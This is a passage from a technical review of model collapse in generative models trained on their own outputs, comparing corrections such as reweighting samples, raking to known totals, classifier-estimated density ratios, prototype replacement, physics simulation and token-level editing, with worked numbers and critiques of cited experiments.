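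Imperfect learning adds errors in every round. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, measure these errors with the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative difference between two densities. Mixing in a share α of fresh real data multiplies the model's divergence from the target by (1−α)². Old errors in the mean example shrink by the same factor when w = α. After ten rounds, about 12 percent of an old error's contribution remains if a tenth of the data is real, and about a millionth remains if half is.

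If learning errors stay above some positive level and are detectable in the samples, the divergence cannot converge to zero, whatever the share of real data, because each round adds new errors even as the effect of old ones fades. These results require the errors to be small, which may take a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. In an experiment on a ten-dimensional mixture of five Gaussians, samples dispersed over 20 rounds when the share of real data was 0.1, spread moderately at 0.5 and stayed stable at 0.9.

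Both analyses of diffusion models describe training on an ideal mixture, in which real data add no sampling noise. A larger real share is therefore always better, and neither analysis gives a best weight like the golden ratio. The trade-off appears only when the real batch is small enough for its sampling noise to matter.

The source of a lasting error also determines what else a developer can do about it. In eight rounds of retraining on CIFAR-10, generated images lost fine detail, and they lost it fastest when the share of real data was small. The loss came from smoothing by the trained network. Stopping the sampler early leaves noise that adds fine-grained variation to an image, so early stopping did not cause the loss, and stopping later would not have prevented it.

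## Reweighting samples to match known facts or an estimated density ratio

A developer can also give synthetic samples different weights, or resample them in proportion to those weights, which has the same effect on average. The weights can come from a few known facts, such as the share of each category in the real data, or from an estimate of the ratio of the target's density to the model's at each point.

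### Projecting onto known averages

Suppose the target p has three categories with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model q produces them with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The developer knows only that the third share should be 0.2. Many distributions satisfy that constraint, and information projection chooses the one closest to the model, which is the distribution r with the smallest KL(r‖q). The mathematician Imre Csiszár worked out the geometry of such projections in 1975.

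In general, the known facts are averages: each feature h_j(x) should average a_j. A category share is the average of a feature that is 1 inside the category and 0 outside it. *The Boltzmann structure of sampling* (2026) derives the solution with Lagrange multipliers, one number ξ_j for each fact. Setting the derivative of KL(r‖q) to zero under the constraints makes log(r(x)/q(x)) a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, so

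r(x) = q(x) · exp(ξ₁h₁(x) + … + ξ_k h_k(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each sample's weight is therefore an exponential function of its features.

In the example, samples from the third category get a weight of 2 and all others get 8/9. The projected shares are 0.533, 0.267 and 0.2. The projection changes only what the known fact requires, so the first category is still twice as common as the second, as in the model, although the true ratio is 5 to 3.

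### When projection reduces error

The main guarantee is the Pythagorean inequality, which *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) states for any closed convex set of distributions over finitely many values. If the target belongs to the set, then

KL(p‖q) ≥ KL(p‖r) + KL(r‖q).

The left side is the error before correction and KL(p‖r) is the error afterwards, so correction reduces the error by at least the distance moved. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, as does the set of all distributions with a given average.

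When the projection matches the target's averages exactly, the two sides are equal, as *Neyman-Pearson Test for Zero-Rate Multiterminal Hypothesis Testing* (2016) also notes. The reduction in error is the average of log(r/q) over the target. This logarithm depends on x only through the features, and the target and the projection have the same feature averages, so averaging over r gives the same number, KL(r‖q).

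In the example, the error falls from 0.047 to 0.003, a drop of 0.044, which equals the distance moved. If the developer knew only that the third share was at least 0.15, the projection would raise it to exactly 0.15. The distance moved would be 0.012, but the error would fall by 0.035, so the inequality can understate the benefit.

The guarantee fails if the fact is wrong. If the developer believes the third share is 0.4, the projection gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the error rises to 0.095, twice that of the uncorrected model. But any assumed share between 0.1 and about 0.33 still reduces the error.

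The developer often has to measure the fact on n real examples, and the sampling error in the measured share adds about 1/(2n) to the KL divergence. With 50 real examples, the projected model has an expected error of about 0.013, compared with 0.047 without correction. Discarding the model and using the observed shares of all three categories gives an expected error of about 0.020. With 500 examples, the observed shares do better, with an error of 0.002 compared with about 0.004 for the projected model. The two methods have equal expected error at about 160 examples.

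Each further independent average measured on the same data adds roughly another 1/(2n) of error, so it is worth including only if it removes more than that. Matching every average would reproduce the real sample. But a total from an outside source, such as a census, can add information that the real sample lacks.

### Tables adjusted to measured totals

Statisticians have used this kind of correction mostly for synthetic tables, whose rows describe invented people. In *Post-processing Private Synthetic Data for Improving Utility on Selected Measures*, Wang, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2023) applied it to tables generated under differential privacy, which adds noise so that the published data reveal little about any individual. They measured selected averages on the real data, also with noise, and resampled the synthetic rows using exponential weights. They gave the corrected and uncorrected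 tables the same total privacy budget to keep the comparison fair.

Across four datasets and four generators, the correction reduced errors in the correlations between columns by 10 to 83 percent. It helped predictions most when the generator was poor. On a mushroom dataset, it raised the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of a classifier trained on one generator's table from 0.60 to 0.86. A classifier trained on real data scored 0.95. With a better generator, the score stayed at 0.93. Matching the averages to within a small tolerance worked better than matching them exactly, presumably because the measured averages were noisy.

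*Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses the same projection to build a synthetic table that preserves the effect of a treatment. It divides the error in the estimated effect into five parts: sampling error in the real data, privacy noise, information the chosen averages leave out, the random draw of synthetic rows, and imperfect matching. The last two arise only when an analyst works from synthetic rows instead of the measured averages. Confidence intervals from analyses that treated the synthetic rows as real contained the true effect at most 35 percent of the time. A retraining loop that treats corrected samples as real data ignores the same sources of error.

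Survey researchers often use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. If it converges, the result is the information projection. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, raked a million synthetic Korean adults, published by NVIDIA, to official totals for sex, age group and province. Over the 204 combinations of these attributes, raking reduced the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares) from 0.0181 to 0.0073. Weighting each combination separately reduced it to zero, but this requires official counts for every combination.

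The remaining distance reflects how the attributes combine, which still depends largely on the model after raking. Raking multiplies the weights of all women by one factor and those of everyone in Seoul by another, so if two attributes are independent in the model's samples, they stay independent. Song and Hong calculated that a population with exactly the right totals but independent attributes would be 0.0520 from the official one, nearly three times as far as the unadjusted personas. *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data* (2026) describes an alternative that matches each column's distribution by changing the rows' values instead of their weights.

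Official totals also change. South Korea's resident register moved by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026, almost as far as the personas were from the April register. Personas raked to the January totals would still be at least 0.009 from the April population, by the triangle inequality.

Correct demographics do not guarantee correct answers to survey questions either. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports raking simulated panels whose demographic shares were off by up to 5.4 percentage points. Raking changed the average error in their answers from 17.56 to 17.71 points when the models had to commit to answers, and from 10.64 to 10.60 when they gave probabilities. Most of the error evidently came from how the models answered for each kind of person, which demographic weights cannot fix.

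### Teaching a model the corrected shares

The generator can also be trained to match the exponentially weighted distribution. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, fine-tune models to match known averages while staying close to the original model in KL divergence. One of the two methods they tried estimates the exponential weights from samples and trains toward the weighted distribution. The other adds a penalty for missing the averages and needs no explicit weights.

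One image model produced too many lions and too few foxes and wolves. The penalty method moved the six species' shares closer to equality, reducing the distance from 0.306 to 0.101. But FID worsened from 15.9 to 21.0, even though it was measured against a balanced set of real images. About 8 percent of the corrected model's images showed animals outside the six species, and some blended several animals. Reweighting the original images would have corrected the shares without creating these images. The damage came from training a network to produce the new shares, which every retraining loop must also do.

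Correction worked better for proteins. One model produced too few structures containing beta strands, a common folding pattern. Correcting its samples using specific knowledge about the target brought the distribution of structures nearly five times closer to that of natural proteins, and 14 percent of the corrected designs failed a plausibility check. Adding more noise during sampling also increased variety, but 74 percent of those designs failed the check.

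Smith and colleagues also corrected a language model that wrote children's stories with too few female characters in some professions and too few male characters in others. Of six professions left out of the correction, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. The Pythagorean inequality allows this because it limits the total error, not the error in each feature.

### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

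If the developer knew both the target density p and the model density q, the ideal weight for a model sample x would be u(x) = p(x)/q(x). Averages over the weighted samples would then match the target's averages for every feature, not just a chosen few. In practice, p is unknown, and many generators do not provide q.

Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to tell real samples from generated ones. Suppose there are n_r real and n_g generated samples in its training set. By Bayes' rule, the best possible estimate of the probability that x is real is

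c(x) = n_r p(x) / (n_r p(x) + n_g q(x)).

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and gives

p(x)/q(x) = (n_g/n_r) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

When the classifier is trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, a sample with an estimated 80 percent probability of being real gets a weight of 4, and one with a 20 percent probability gets a weight of 1/4.

Grover and colleagues first used the weights to evaluate two image models trained on CIFAR-10. Weighting lowered FID from 20.4 to 17.3 for one model and from 58.7 to 55.8 for the other. Separate sets of real images scored 5.2, so the weights removed only part of the error. The experiment did not retrain the models, and these scores are for the weighted samples.

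A second experiment did train on weighted samples, although the trained model was a classifier. It learned to recognise handwritten characters from more than 1,600 classes, with only 20 examples of each. Training on real data alone gave an accuracy of 66.0 percent. Adding generated images without weights left accuracy at 66.0 percent, while adding them with weights raised it to 68.2 percent. The gain depended on keeping the real data, since generated images alone gave only 44.3 percent without weights and 44.8 percent with them.

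The classifier can also give good samples too little weight. Grover and colleagues found that it gave some reasonable characters very low weights, possibly because of a tiny disconnected speck. A classifier flexible enough to memorise the real examples would give every generated sample a weight near zero.

Developers can check whether a set of weights helps. For any positive weights u, the KL divergence from the target falls by

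E_p[log u(x)] − log E_q[u(x)],

so the weights help only if this is positive. The first average needs real examples, preferably ones the classifier has not seen, and the second needs model samples. With few samples, the check is too optimistic on average, because the logarithm of an estimated average tends to be too low.

### Effective sample size

Even exact weights have a cost. When a few samples carry most of the weight, the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over a much smaller sample. The standard measure is the effective sample size,

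n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the actual number of samples if all weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single sample has nearly all the weight. In the three-category example, weights of 2 and 8/9 give an effective sample size that is 90 percent of the actual number. Song and Hong's personas were already close to the official totals, so the figure after raking was 99.8 percent.

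Larger corrections can reduce the effective sample size far more. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, Degli Esposti (2026) raked an artificial population with 15 attributes, which left an effective sample size of 1.2 percent. A city drawn from those weights would consist mostly of copies of a few people. Degli Esposti instead samples new people from the exponential formula, which avoids unequal weights but matches the required totals only to within about 3 percent.

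Each independent correction divides the effective sample size by a further factor. In one simulation, Smith and colleagues raised the frequency of each of k independent features from 50 to 80 percent. Each feature multiplies the average squared weight by 1.36, which divides the effective sample size by the same amount. With 30 features, 100,000 samples have an effective sample size of only about ten. This fits their finding that with more than 30 features, usually no weighting of the samples they had drawn could meet all the constraints. The penalty method still removed most of the error with 1,000 features, because it draws new samples as the model improves.

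A model that has lost variety is especially hard to correct by reweighting. If the target is a Gaussian with variance 1 and the model has the same mean but variance v, exact weights reduce the effective sample size to a fraction √(2v−1)/v of the actual size. At v = 0.8 this fraction is 97 percent in one dimension, but only 4 percent in 100 independent dimensions. At v = 0.5 the variance of the weights becomes infinite, and the fraction tends to zero as the sample grows. In the simplest collapse with 100 samples per round, the model's expected variance is below one half after 70 rounds. Exact weights therefore fail long before the model has shrunk to a point, even though its density is still positive everywhere.

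### Flattening and clipping the weights

Flattening raises every weight to a power β between 0 and 1, which brings the weights closer together. The weighted distribution is then proportional to p(x)^β · q(x)^(1−β), partway between the model and the target. Unlike mixing, flattening averages the logarithms of the densities, so it turns two Gaussians into a single Gaussian between them.

The table shows the effect of flattening on the earlier Gaussian example, where the target has mean 0 and variance 1 and the model has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The weights use the exact density ratio, and the distance is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance.

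| Power β | Mean | Variance | Squared distance from target | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 1 (exact weights) | 0 | 1 | 0 | tends to 0 |

A power of one half removes more than half of the squared distance and reduces the effective sample size by 13 percent. Higher powers reduce the bias further, but the loss of effective sample size rises steeply. The power should be closer to 1 when the developer can generate more samples.

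Clipping instead caps the largest weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In the three-category example, the exact weights are 0.83, 1 and 2. Capping them at 1.5 and rescaling gives shares of 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158 and an error of 0.006, compared with 0.047 for the uncorrected model. The category that the model most underproduces is still underrepresented, which is a drawback in retraining because rare samples tend to disappear first.

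Grover and colleagues compared several versions of their weights by estimating the averages of 2,048 image features. For one model, the squared error was 0.0026 without weights, 0.0015 with full weights and 0.0011 with weights raised to the power one quarter. For the other, the error was 0.0116 without weights and 0.0257 with full weights, but dividing the full weights by their sum reduced it to 0.0046. Weights raised to the power one quarter also did worse than no weights for that model, perhaps because Grover and colleagues did not rescale them to average 1. They also tried clipping the weights, but with a minimum instead of a maximum. Small minimums changed the error little, and a minimum of 1 increased it for both models.

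Variance made up less than a tenth of the error in all these cases. The main problem was that the estimated weights were wrong, which generating more samples would not have fixed.

Variance mattered more when Grover and colleagues used a learned simulator to predict a simulated robot's total reward over 100 steps. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps, so errors and variance accumulate. For a swimming robot whose true reward was 36.7, the unweighted estimate was 100.4 and the weighted estimate was 25.7. Weighting only the first 80 steps gave 47.6, which was slightly closer. Weighting halved the error when averaged over three robots.

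### What reweighting cannot restore

The density ratio has no finite value where the model's density is zero and the target's is not. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) notes that reweighting fails in this case. For example, reweighting cannot restore a category that the model never produces, even if the category's true share is known exactly.

Very rare samples cause almost the same problem. Suppose the third category makes up one in a thousand of the model's outputs, and just one appears among 1,000 samples. Restoring the category's share to 0.2 gives that one sample a fifth of the total weight. The share is then correct, but the next model must learn everything else about the category from a single example. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 25.

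Matching known averages also does not stop the rest of the distribution from collapsing. Suppose a loop with three categories trains only on synthetic samples, 100 per round, and reweights them each time so that the third category's share is 0.2. The weights don't correct the balance between the first two categories, which keeps drifting through sampling error. If x is the first category's share of those two, the expected value of x(1−x) falls by about 1/80 of its value each round, and after 100 rounds only 28 percent of it is left. Eventually one of the two categories disappears for good, leaving shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which still match the known average.

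### Reweighting a pool that contains real data

Reweighting real and synthetic samples as one pool reduces both problems. The real samples cover regions that the model has stopped producing, so the exact weights, which are the target's density divided by the pool's, never exceed 1/α, where α is the real share of the pool. With these weights, the effective sample size of a large pool is at least the number of real examples in it. For the Gaussians in the table, exact weights would make 100 real and 100 synthetic points worth about 180 real ones, whereas reweighting the synthetic points alone fails.

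*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) applied this idea to text of unknown origin. By Bayes' rule, the ideal weight for a document in the pool is proportional to the probability that a human wrote it. Drayson et al. estimated this probability with a detector trained on human text and the output of 27 language models, then redrew the training set in each generation with unequal probabilities.

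Drayson and colleagues used much more extreme weights than Bayes' rule calls for. Their detector's training data were 71 percent machine-written, which biased it toward labeling text as synthetic. To compensate, they raised the estimated probability of human authorship to a power of about 7.5, which widens the differences between weights. A document with a 90 percent probability of being human is then about 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 50 percent probability, instead of 1.8 times. The usual remedy for unbalanced training data is to multiply the odds by a constant, about 2.4 for an evenly mixed pool. The extreme weights act almost like a filter that rejects doubtful text, although a limit of ten draws per document prevents a few documents from dominating.

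In one experiment, two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text through nine generations of retraining. When the pool held equal amounts of human and synthetic text, resampling left the final perplexity 1.5 to 26 percent lower than training on the whole pool. The largest gain was for GPT-2 with unrestricted sampling, which had produced the most incoherent text. In a harder setting, with less human text and synthetic text from several generations, the same model's final perplexity was 29.7 with resampling and 31.8 without it. The first model in the series had scored 29.3, so resampling prevented most of the deterioration but did not improve on that starting point.

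With the even mixture, the resampled models also did better than models trained on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable. But the resampled training set was 1.5 times the size of the pool, and so three times the size of the human dataset. Every model trained for one pass over its data, so the resampled models trained on three times as many examples as the human-only models, including repeated human documents. This extra training may explain some or all of the advantage. A comparison with the same number of training steps would show whether it does.

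The method also depends on how well the detector recognises new generators. Its accuracy was 95 percent on text like its training data, but 86 percent on unfamiliar kinds of text, including GPT-4 output. In the uncorrected loop, synthetic text became easier to detect as the models deteriorated, so the correction is most reliable when the samples are already poor. The detector could not identify text from a generator that matched human writing perfectly, but that text would need no correction. Text that is hard to detect but still wrong, for example in its facts or its mix of topics, would keep too much weight.

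## Moving individual samples: prototypes, physics simulators and text editing

Some correctors change the samples themselves, whereas reweighting only changes how much each sample counts. These correctors can repair a malformed digit or lift a foot out of the floor, but they require a way to determine how each sample should change.

### Replacing digits with prototypes

*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* tests such a corrector on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gillman and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 12,000 images for 20 passes, then ran 50 rounds of retraining. In each round, the model generated between 0.2 and 1.5 synthetic images per real one, with equal numbers of each digit, and trained for one pass over the real and synthetic images together.

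Before the loop started, they divided the real images of each digit into 16 clusters of similar images and averaged each cluster. The corrector then replaced every synthetic image with the nearest of the 16 averages for its digit. Each average blends about 75 real images.

After 50 rounds at λ = 1.5, the uncorrected model produced many illegible digits, while the corrected model's digits were clearer. FID, computed here with a small network trained on digits, was generally lower with correction, and the advantage grew with λ. The paper shows these scores only as graphs.

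The corrected data contain at most 160 distinct images. At λ = 1.5 there are 18,000 corrected images, so each prototype appears more than 100 times on average, and all variation within a cluster is lost. The size of this loss depends on how many independent features vary among images of a digit. If only one Gaussian feature varied, the best 16 prototypes would preserve 99 percent of the variance. With ten independent features, rate-distortion theory limits 16 prototypes to 43 percent, and with 100 features to about 5 percent. In the ten-feature case, a training set that is 60 percent prototypes, as at λ = 1.5, has at most 66 percent of the target's variance.

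FID penalises lost variance, so the lower scores suggest that the corrected loop did less damage overall than the uncorrected one. They do not show that it preserved the variety of real digits, which would have required a measure such as recall. The training schedule also gave the prototypes little time to dominate the model's output. Later rounds used a learning rate 400 times lower than the initial one. Summed over all training steps, the learning rate for the 50 rounds at λ = 1.5 comes to only about 3 percent of the total for the first model.

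The prototypes come from the same 12,000 images that stay in the training set, so the corrector adds no information beyond the real data. The synthetic images determine only how often each prototype appears. Errors in the current model can affect the next model through the corrected data only by changing these frequencies, so the loop's stability is unsurprising. A developer could add the prototypes to the real images without generating anything. Gillman and colleagues did not try this or compare the digit loop with further training on real images alone. Their experiment therefore shows that prototypes are better training data than the model's uncorrected samples, but not that adding either to the real images helps.

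They also tried other numbers of clusters, from 1 to 1,024 per digit. Sixteen worked best, although any reasonably large number gave the same general trend. With 1,024 clusters and about 1,200 real images per digit, most clusters would contain a single image, so the corrector would mostly replace each synthetic image with the nearest real one.

### Imitating motions in a physics simulator

In their second experiment, Gillman and colleagues use a diffusion model that generates human motion as a sequence of skeleton poses from a description, such as a request to crawl across the floor. The model does not enforce physics, so feet may slide, float or sink into the ground.

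The corrector is an imitation policy, a program trained to make a simulated body copy a given motion. At each time step, the policy compares the body's current pose with the next pose in the generated motion and chooses how to move the joints. The simulator applies these commands, together with gravity and contact forces, and computes the resulting pose. The simulated poses then replace the generated motion. If a foot goes through the floor in the generated motion, the simulated foot stops at the surface, and the policy copies the rest of the motion as closely as it can.

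The full training set had 2,794 motions, and smaller experiments used random subsets of 64, 128 or 256. The synthetic-to-real ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 with the full set and from 0.25 to 1 with the subsets, giving 17 combinations, each run for 50 rounds. All three methods (corrected, uncorrected and real data only) trained on the same number of batches. With 64 real motions, the real-data baseline passed over them 16 times per round. At λ = 1, the corrected and uncorrected methods passed over them only eight times per round and spent the rest of their training on synthetic motions.

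Without correction, the loop with 64 motions and λ = 1 collapsed. Its FID and diversity scores diverged, and its matching score, which measures how well motions fit their descriptions, did not improve. Correction gave better and steadier scores. With 2,794 motions, the uncorrected loop deteriorated less, leaving less for correction to improve. Some motions were still wrong. For example, when the prompt described a person raising a hand to the face, the uncorrected model made the figure slide sideways and twist its forearm unnaturally.

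The corrected loop at best matched the real-data baseline. With the full training set, its average FID approached the baseline at every ratio. With 64 motions, repeated runs approached the baseline at ratios up to 0.75 but were less stable at λ = 1.

The diversity score can also stay high when each description always produces the same motion, because it measures variance across motions generated from many descriptions. Gillman and colleagues show roughly this kind of collapse on their project page for the loop with 64 motions.

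The corrector may also have had the advantage of learning from more real data than the real-data baseline. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Morph* that imitation policies of this kind typically learn from large collections of recorded human motion. If this one did, the corrected loop indirectly used far more than 64 real motions and still did not clearly beat training on those 64 alone.

### Physically correct motions and the distribution they form

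Li and colleagues trained their own imitation policy entirely on generated motions. They then fine-tuned the generator on the simulated versions and kept the simulator as a final step for each motion it produced. The table gives FID for four generators.

| Generator | Original output | After simulation | Fine-tuned, then simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDM | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.482 |
| MotionDiffuse | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.568 |
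| T2M-GPT | 0.116 | 0.133 | 0.105 |
| MoMask | 0.045 | 0.074 | 0.041 |

The simulator eliminated ground penetration for all four generators but worsened FID in every case. Each motion can become more plausible while the overall distribution of motions becomes less realistic.

This can happen even when the physical rule is right. Suppose a real foot rests on the floor at height 0, and the heights of generated feet have Gaussian errors with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 cm. Raising every sunken foot to floor level never increases its error, and it halves the mean squared error. But it corrects only the feet that are too low, so the average height rises from 0 to 0.4 cm. If the next model learns that average and its errors have the same standard deviation, the same correction raises the average to 0.63 cm, and after five rounds it reaches 1 cm. A simulator avoids this bias because gravity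 pulls floating feet down, but it can introduce others.

The simulator contains no chairs, stairs or water, so a figure told to sit on a chair may fall over. Li and colleagues therefore keep the original motion whenever the simulated one moves the joints by more than a threshold τ on average. Raising τ acts like increasing the correction strength, because larger corrections are accepted. At τ = 0.1, the simulator removes 85 percent of the ground penetration in MoMask's motions, and FID rises only from 0.045 to 0.048. At τ = 0.5, no penetration remains, but FID is 0.074. At τ = 1, foot sliding falls further, but FID reaches 0.084 and the diversity score drops from 9.64 to 9.26.

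The policy's training data matter too. When Li and colleagues trained the policy on real motions instead, FID after simulation was 0.179 rather than 0.074. They attribute this to the difference between real motions and the generated ones the policy has to copy. Gillman and colleagues' corrector may have had the same problem.

Fine-tuning on simulated motions more than made up for the loss in FID, and further rounds with MoMask lowered FID to 0.038 and then 0.034. This is encouraging because the loop improved on the first-generation model even though the fine-tuning data came from generated motions. But Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a generator on its uncorrected motions, or train it for longer on real ones. Either comparison could show whether the gain came from the simulator or from the extra training.

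Other researchers have used imitation policies at different points. *PhysiInter* (2025) applies one to the training data for two-person motions and again to the finished output, because some physical errors survive training. *Skeleton2Stage* (2026) uses one only to score generated dances, and the score serves as a reward for fine-tuning the generator.

Outside human motion, much recent work enforces physical equations while the model generates a sample. *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (2025) repeatedly projects unfinished samples onto the constraints, without retraining the model. The same conflict appears here. According to *ProFlow* (2026), strict projection can reduce the statistical quality of samples, whereas gentler guidance often leaves violations. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) identifies preserving variability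 as the main challenge. *Manifold Attracting Flow Matching* (2026) aims to satisfy new constraints without pushing samples away from the patterns learned from data.

*Ambient Dataloops* (2026) repeatedly restores a noisy dataset with the current model and trains the next model on the result. It treats the restored samples as less noisy than before, but not as clean, which limits the effect of restoration errors on the next model. The method can make results worse if the number of rounds or the assumed rate of improvement is wrong, and the paper recommends using fresh data instead whenever they are available.

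### When moving samples amounts to mixing

The stability theorem covers these correctors only if they are valid as defined earlier, meaning the distribution of the moved points approaches a mixture of the current model and the best model.

Let Π be a function that moves points, and apply it to n samples from the current model. Let F̂_n(v) be the fraction of moved points whose coordinates are all at most those of v. Let F_γ(v) be the corresponding probability under the mixture (p_model + γ·p_best)/(1+γ). The function Π is valid if, for some γ between zero and infinity,

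E[ max over v of |F̂_n(v) − F_γ(v)| ] → 0 as n → ∞.

It does not matter which original point goes where.

The Gaussian example in Gillman and colleagues meets this condition because it redraws every point from the mixture. A share γ/(1+γ) of the new points must come from the target, so the function replaces samples more than it corrects them.

In one dimension, a function can correct samples without random draws by moving the point at each percentile of the model to the same percentile of the mixture. For a model with standard deviation 0.5 and a target with standard deviation 1 and the same mean, full correction would double each point's distance from the mean. But constructing this function still requires knowing the target's percentiles.

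The digit corrector fails the condition at every γ. It maps every image to one of 160 prototypes, so at least one prototype receives at least 1/160 of the corrected images. If the models have smooth densities, as the theory assumes, any mixture of them gives each single image zero probability. The cumulative distributions of the corrected images and the mixture therefore differ by at least 1/320 somewhere, however many samples there are.

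At any finite γ, the mixture retains a share 1/(1+γ) of the model's own samples, including physically impossible motions. A simulator that removes every impossible motion can therefore be valid only at γ = ∞, where the corrected motions must follow p_best exactly. They must then match its proportions of crawling, jumping and waving, which physics does not determine. Gillman and colleagues assume that the simulator resembles an ideal corrector, but do not show that it meets this condition.

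One simple way to test a corrector is to apply it to real data. Mixing p_best with itself changes nothing, so a valid corrector must leave the distribution of the best model's samples unchanged. If the model family fits well, it should also leave the distribution of real data nearly unchanged. The digit corrector would turn real digits into the same 160 averages. The simulator could be tested by computing FID on real motions before and after correction, but the paper does not report this. The MoMask results give reason for concern, because simulation increased the FID of motions that were already close to the real distribution.

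A corrector can also stabilise a loop when its output doesn't resemble the target. If it replaced every sample with the same blank image, the synthetic data would be identical in every round and couldn't carry errors from one model to the next. This effect may partly explain the steadier scores in both experiments. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that the theorem's mechanism is operating, and the comparison with real data matters more.

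### Editing a few tokens of human text

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, first measured how uncorrected synthetic text affects a language model. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 50 billion tokens, with different proportions of human text and text written by another model. On one group of test domains, average perplexity rose from 21 with human text alone to 52 with synthetic text alone. Selecting the synthetic passages that most resembled human text barely helped, as one would expect if the synthetic text lacked whole regions of the human distribution.

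Their remedy, token-level editing, starts from human text. A language model, Llama-3-8B, calculates the probability of each token given the preceding ones. If a token's probability is at least 0.99, the method draws a replacement from the model's eight most likely tokens. It leaves all other tokens unchanged, which preserves the unusual parts of the text. Because the input is human text, the method adds a small amount of model output to real data rather than correcting synthetic samples.

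Editing probably changes very few tokens. If a token with a probability of at least 0.99 is resampled at an ordinary temperature, the replacement will differ from the original at most 1 percent of the time. In the biomedical text that Zhu and colleagues analysed, 27 percent of tokens had a probability of at least 0.9. Even if all of these exceeded 0.99, editing would change fewer than three tokens in a thousand.

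The reported gains are large for such a small change, but the biomedical gain for OLMo-1B may be no larger than the variation between runs. When OLMo-1B, a model with one billion parameters, continued training on biomedical text, its average score on five tests was 38.8 with the original text and 40.9 with the edited text. In finance the scores were 47.9 and 50.2, and in mathematics 16.3 and 16.6. Llama-3-8B gained 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.8 in finance. But in a separate comparison of thresholds on biomedical text, the same threshold of 0.99 gave an average of only 38.7. If that comparison used OLMo-1B, as seems likely from the scores, two runs with the same threshold differed by 2.2 points, about as much as the 2.1-point gain from editing.

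The comparison of thresholds also shows that editing unlikely tokens is risky. Replacing tokens with a probability of at most 0.1, about 35 percent of the text, lowered the average to 35.7. This is a much larger change, and it rewrites the unlikely passages that repeated retraining tends to lose.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof for linear regression with d coefficients, T examples and noise variance σ². Retraining for n rounds on fully synthetic labels gives a test error of nσ²d/(T−d−1), which grows without limit as n increases. They state that the error never exceeds 2σ²d/(T−d−1) if each round edits only some labels. This bound cannot hold for every kind of editing, because an editor that replaced all the labels each round would reproduce the fully synthetic loop. A second version of the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the edits shrink by a constant factor from round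 to round. The language experiments edited the text once, not in a loop, so they do not test either version.

### Answers from a stronger model

Rewriting changes more of the text. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models improved the quality of web text by rephrasing it in a more formal style. The rewriting model acts as a reference for wording and facts, while the original text still determines which topics appear and how often. If the original text is itself synthetic, a stronger model can correct wrong answers, but it won't add questions missing from the weaker model's output.

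In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five small language models each write new questions, while a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, checked and standardised the answers. Each of five rounds added 500 examples to the accumulated human and synthetic data, and training restarted from the same initial model. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics and science tests. Self-Instruct is a standard method in which a model invents new tasks from a few examples, and KITE is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

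| Model | Human data only | Self-Instruct | Token-level editing | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.92 | 71.45 | 71.98 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 60.70 | 60.04 | 60.70 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.48 | 46.70 | 47.75 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.55 | 43.90 | 44.57 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.45 | 57.56 | 58.44 | 59.19 |

Self-Instruct did worse than human data alone for every model, even though gpt-5-mini had checked its answers. So correct answers were not enough to make these synthetic questions useful.

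Token-level editing made almost no difference. Of its 20 test scores, 16 match those for human data to two decimal places, even though each is an average over three runs. Luo and colleagues say their version edits model-generated data, but the close match suggests that the edited training set was nearly the same as the human one, as the calculation above would predict.

KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. It directs the model to write questions about skills it lacks, adds noise to the writing, and then selects questions on which the model's answers disagree. Luo and colleagues argue that help from a stronger model cannot explain the gain, because the other methods had it too, though they acknowledge that the answers involve some distillation, meaning that the small models partly learn from the larger one. The comparison with the other methods shows only that this help was not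 sufficient for the gain. KITE may work by finding the questions on which the help is most valuable, and the human-data baseline had no such help.

### Noise as a correction for narrow text

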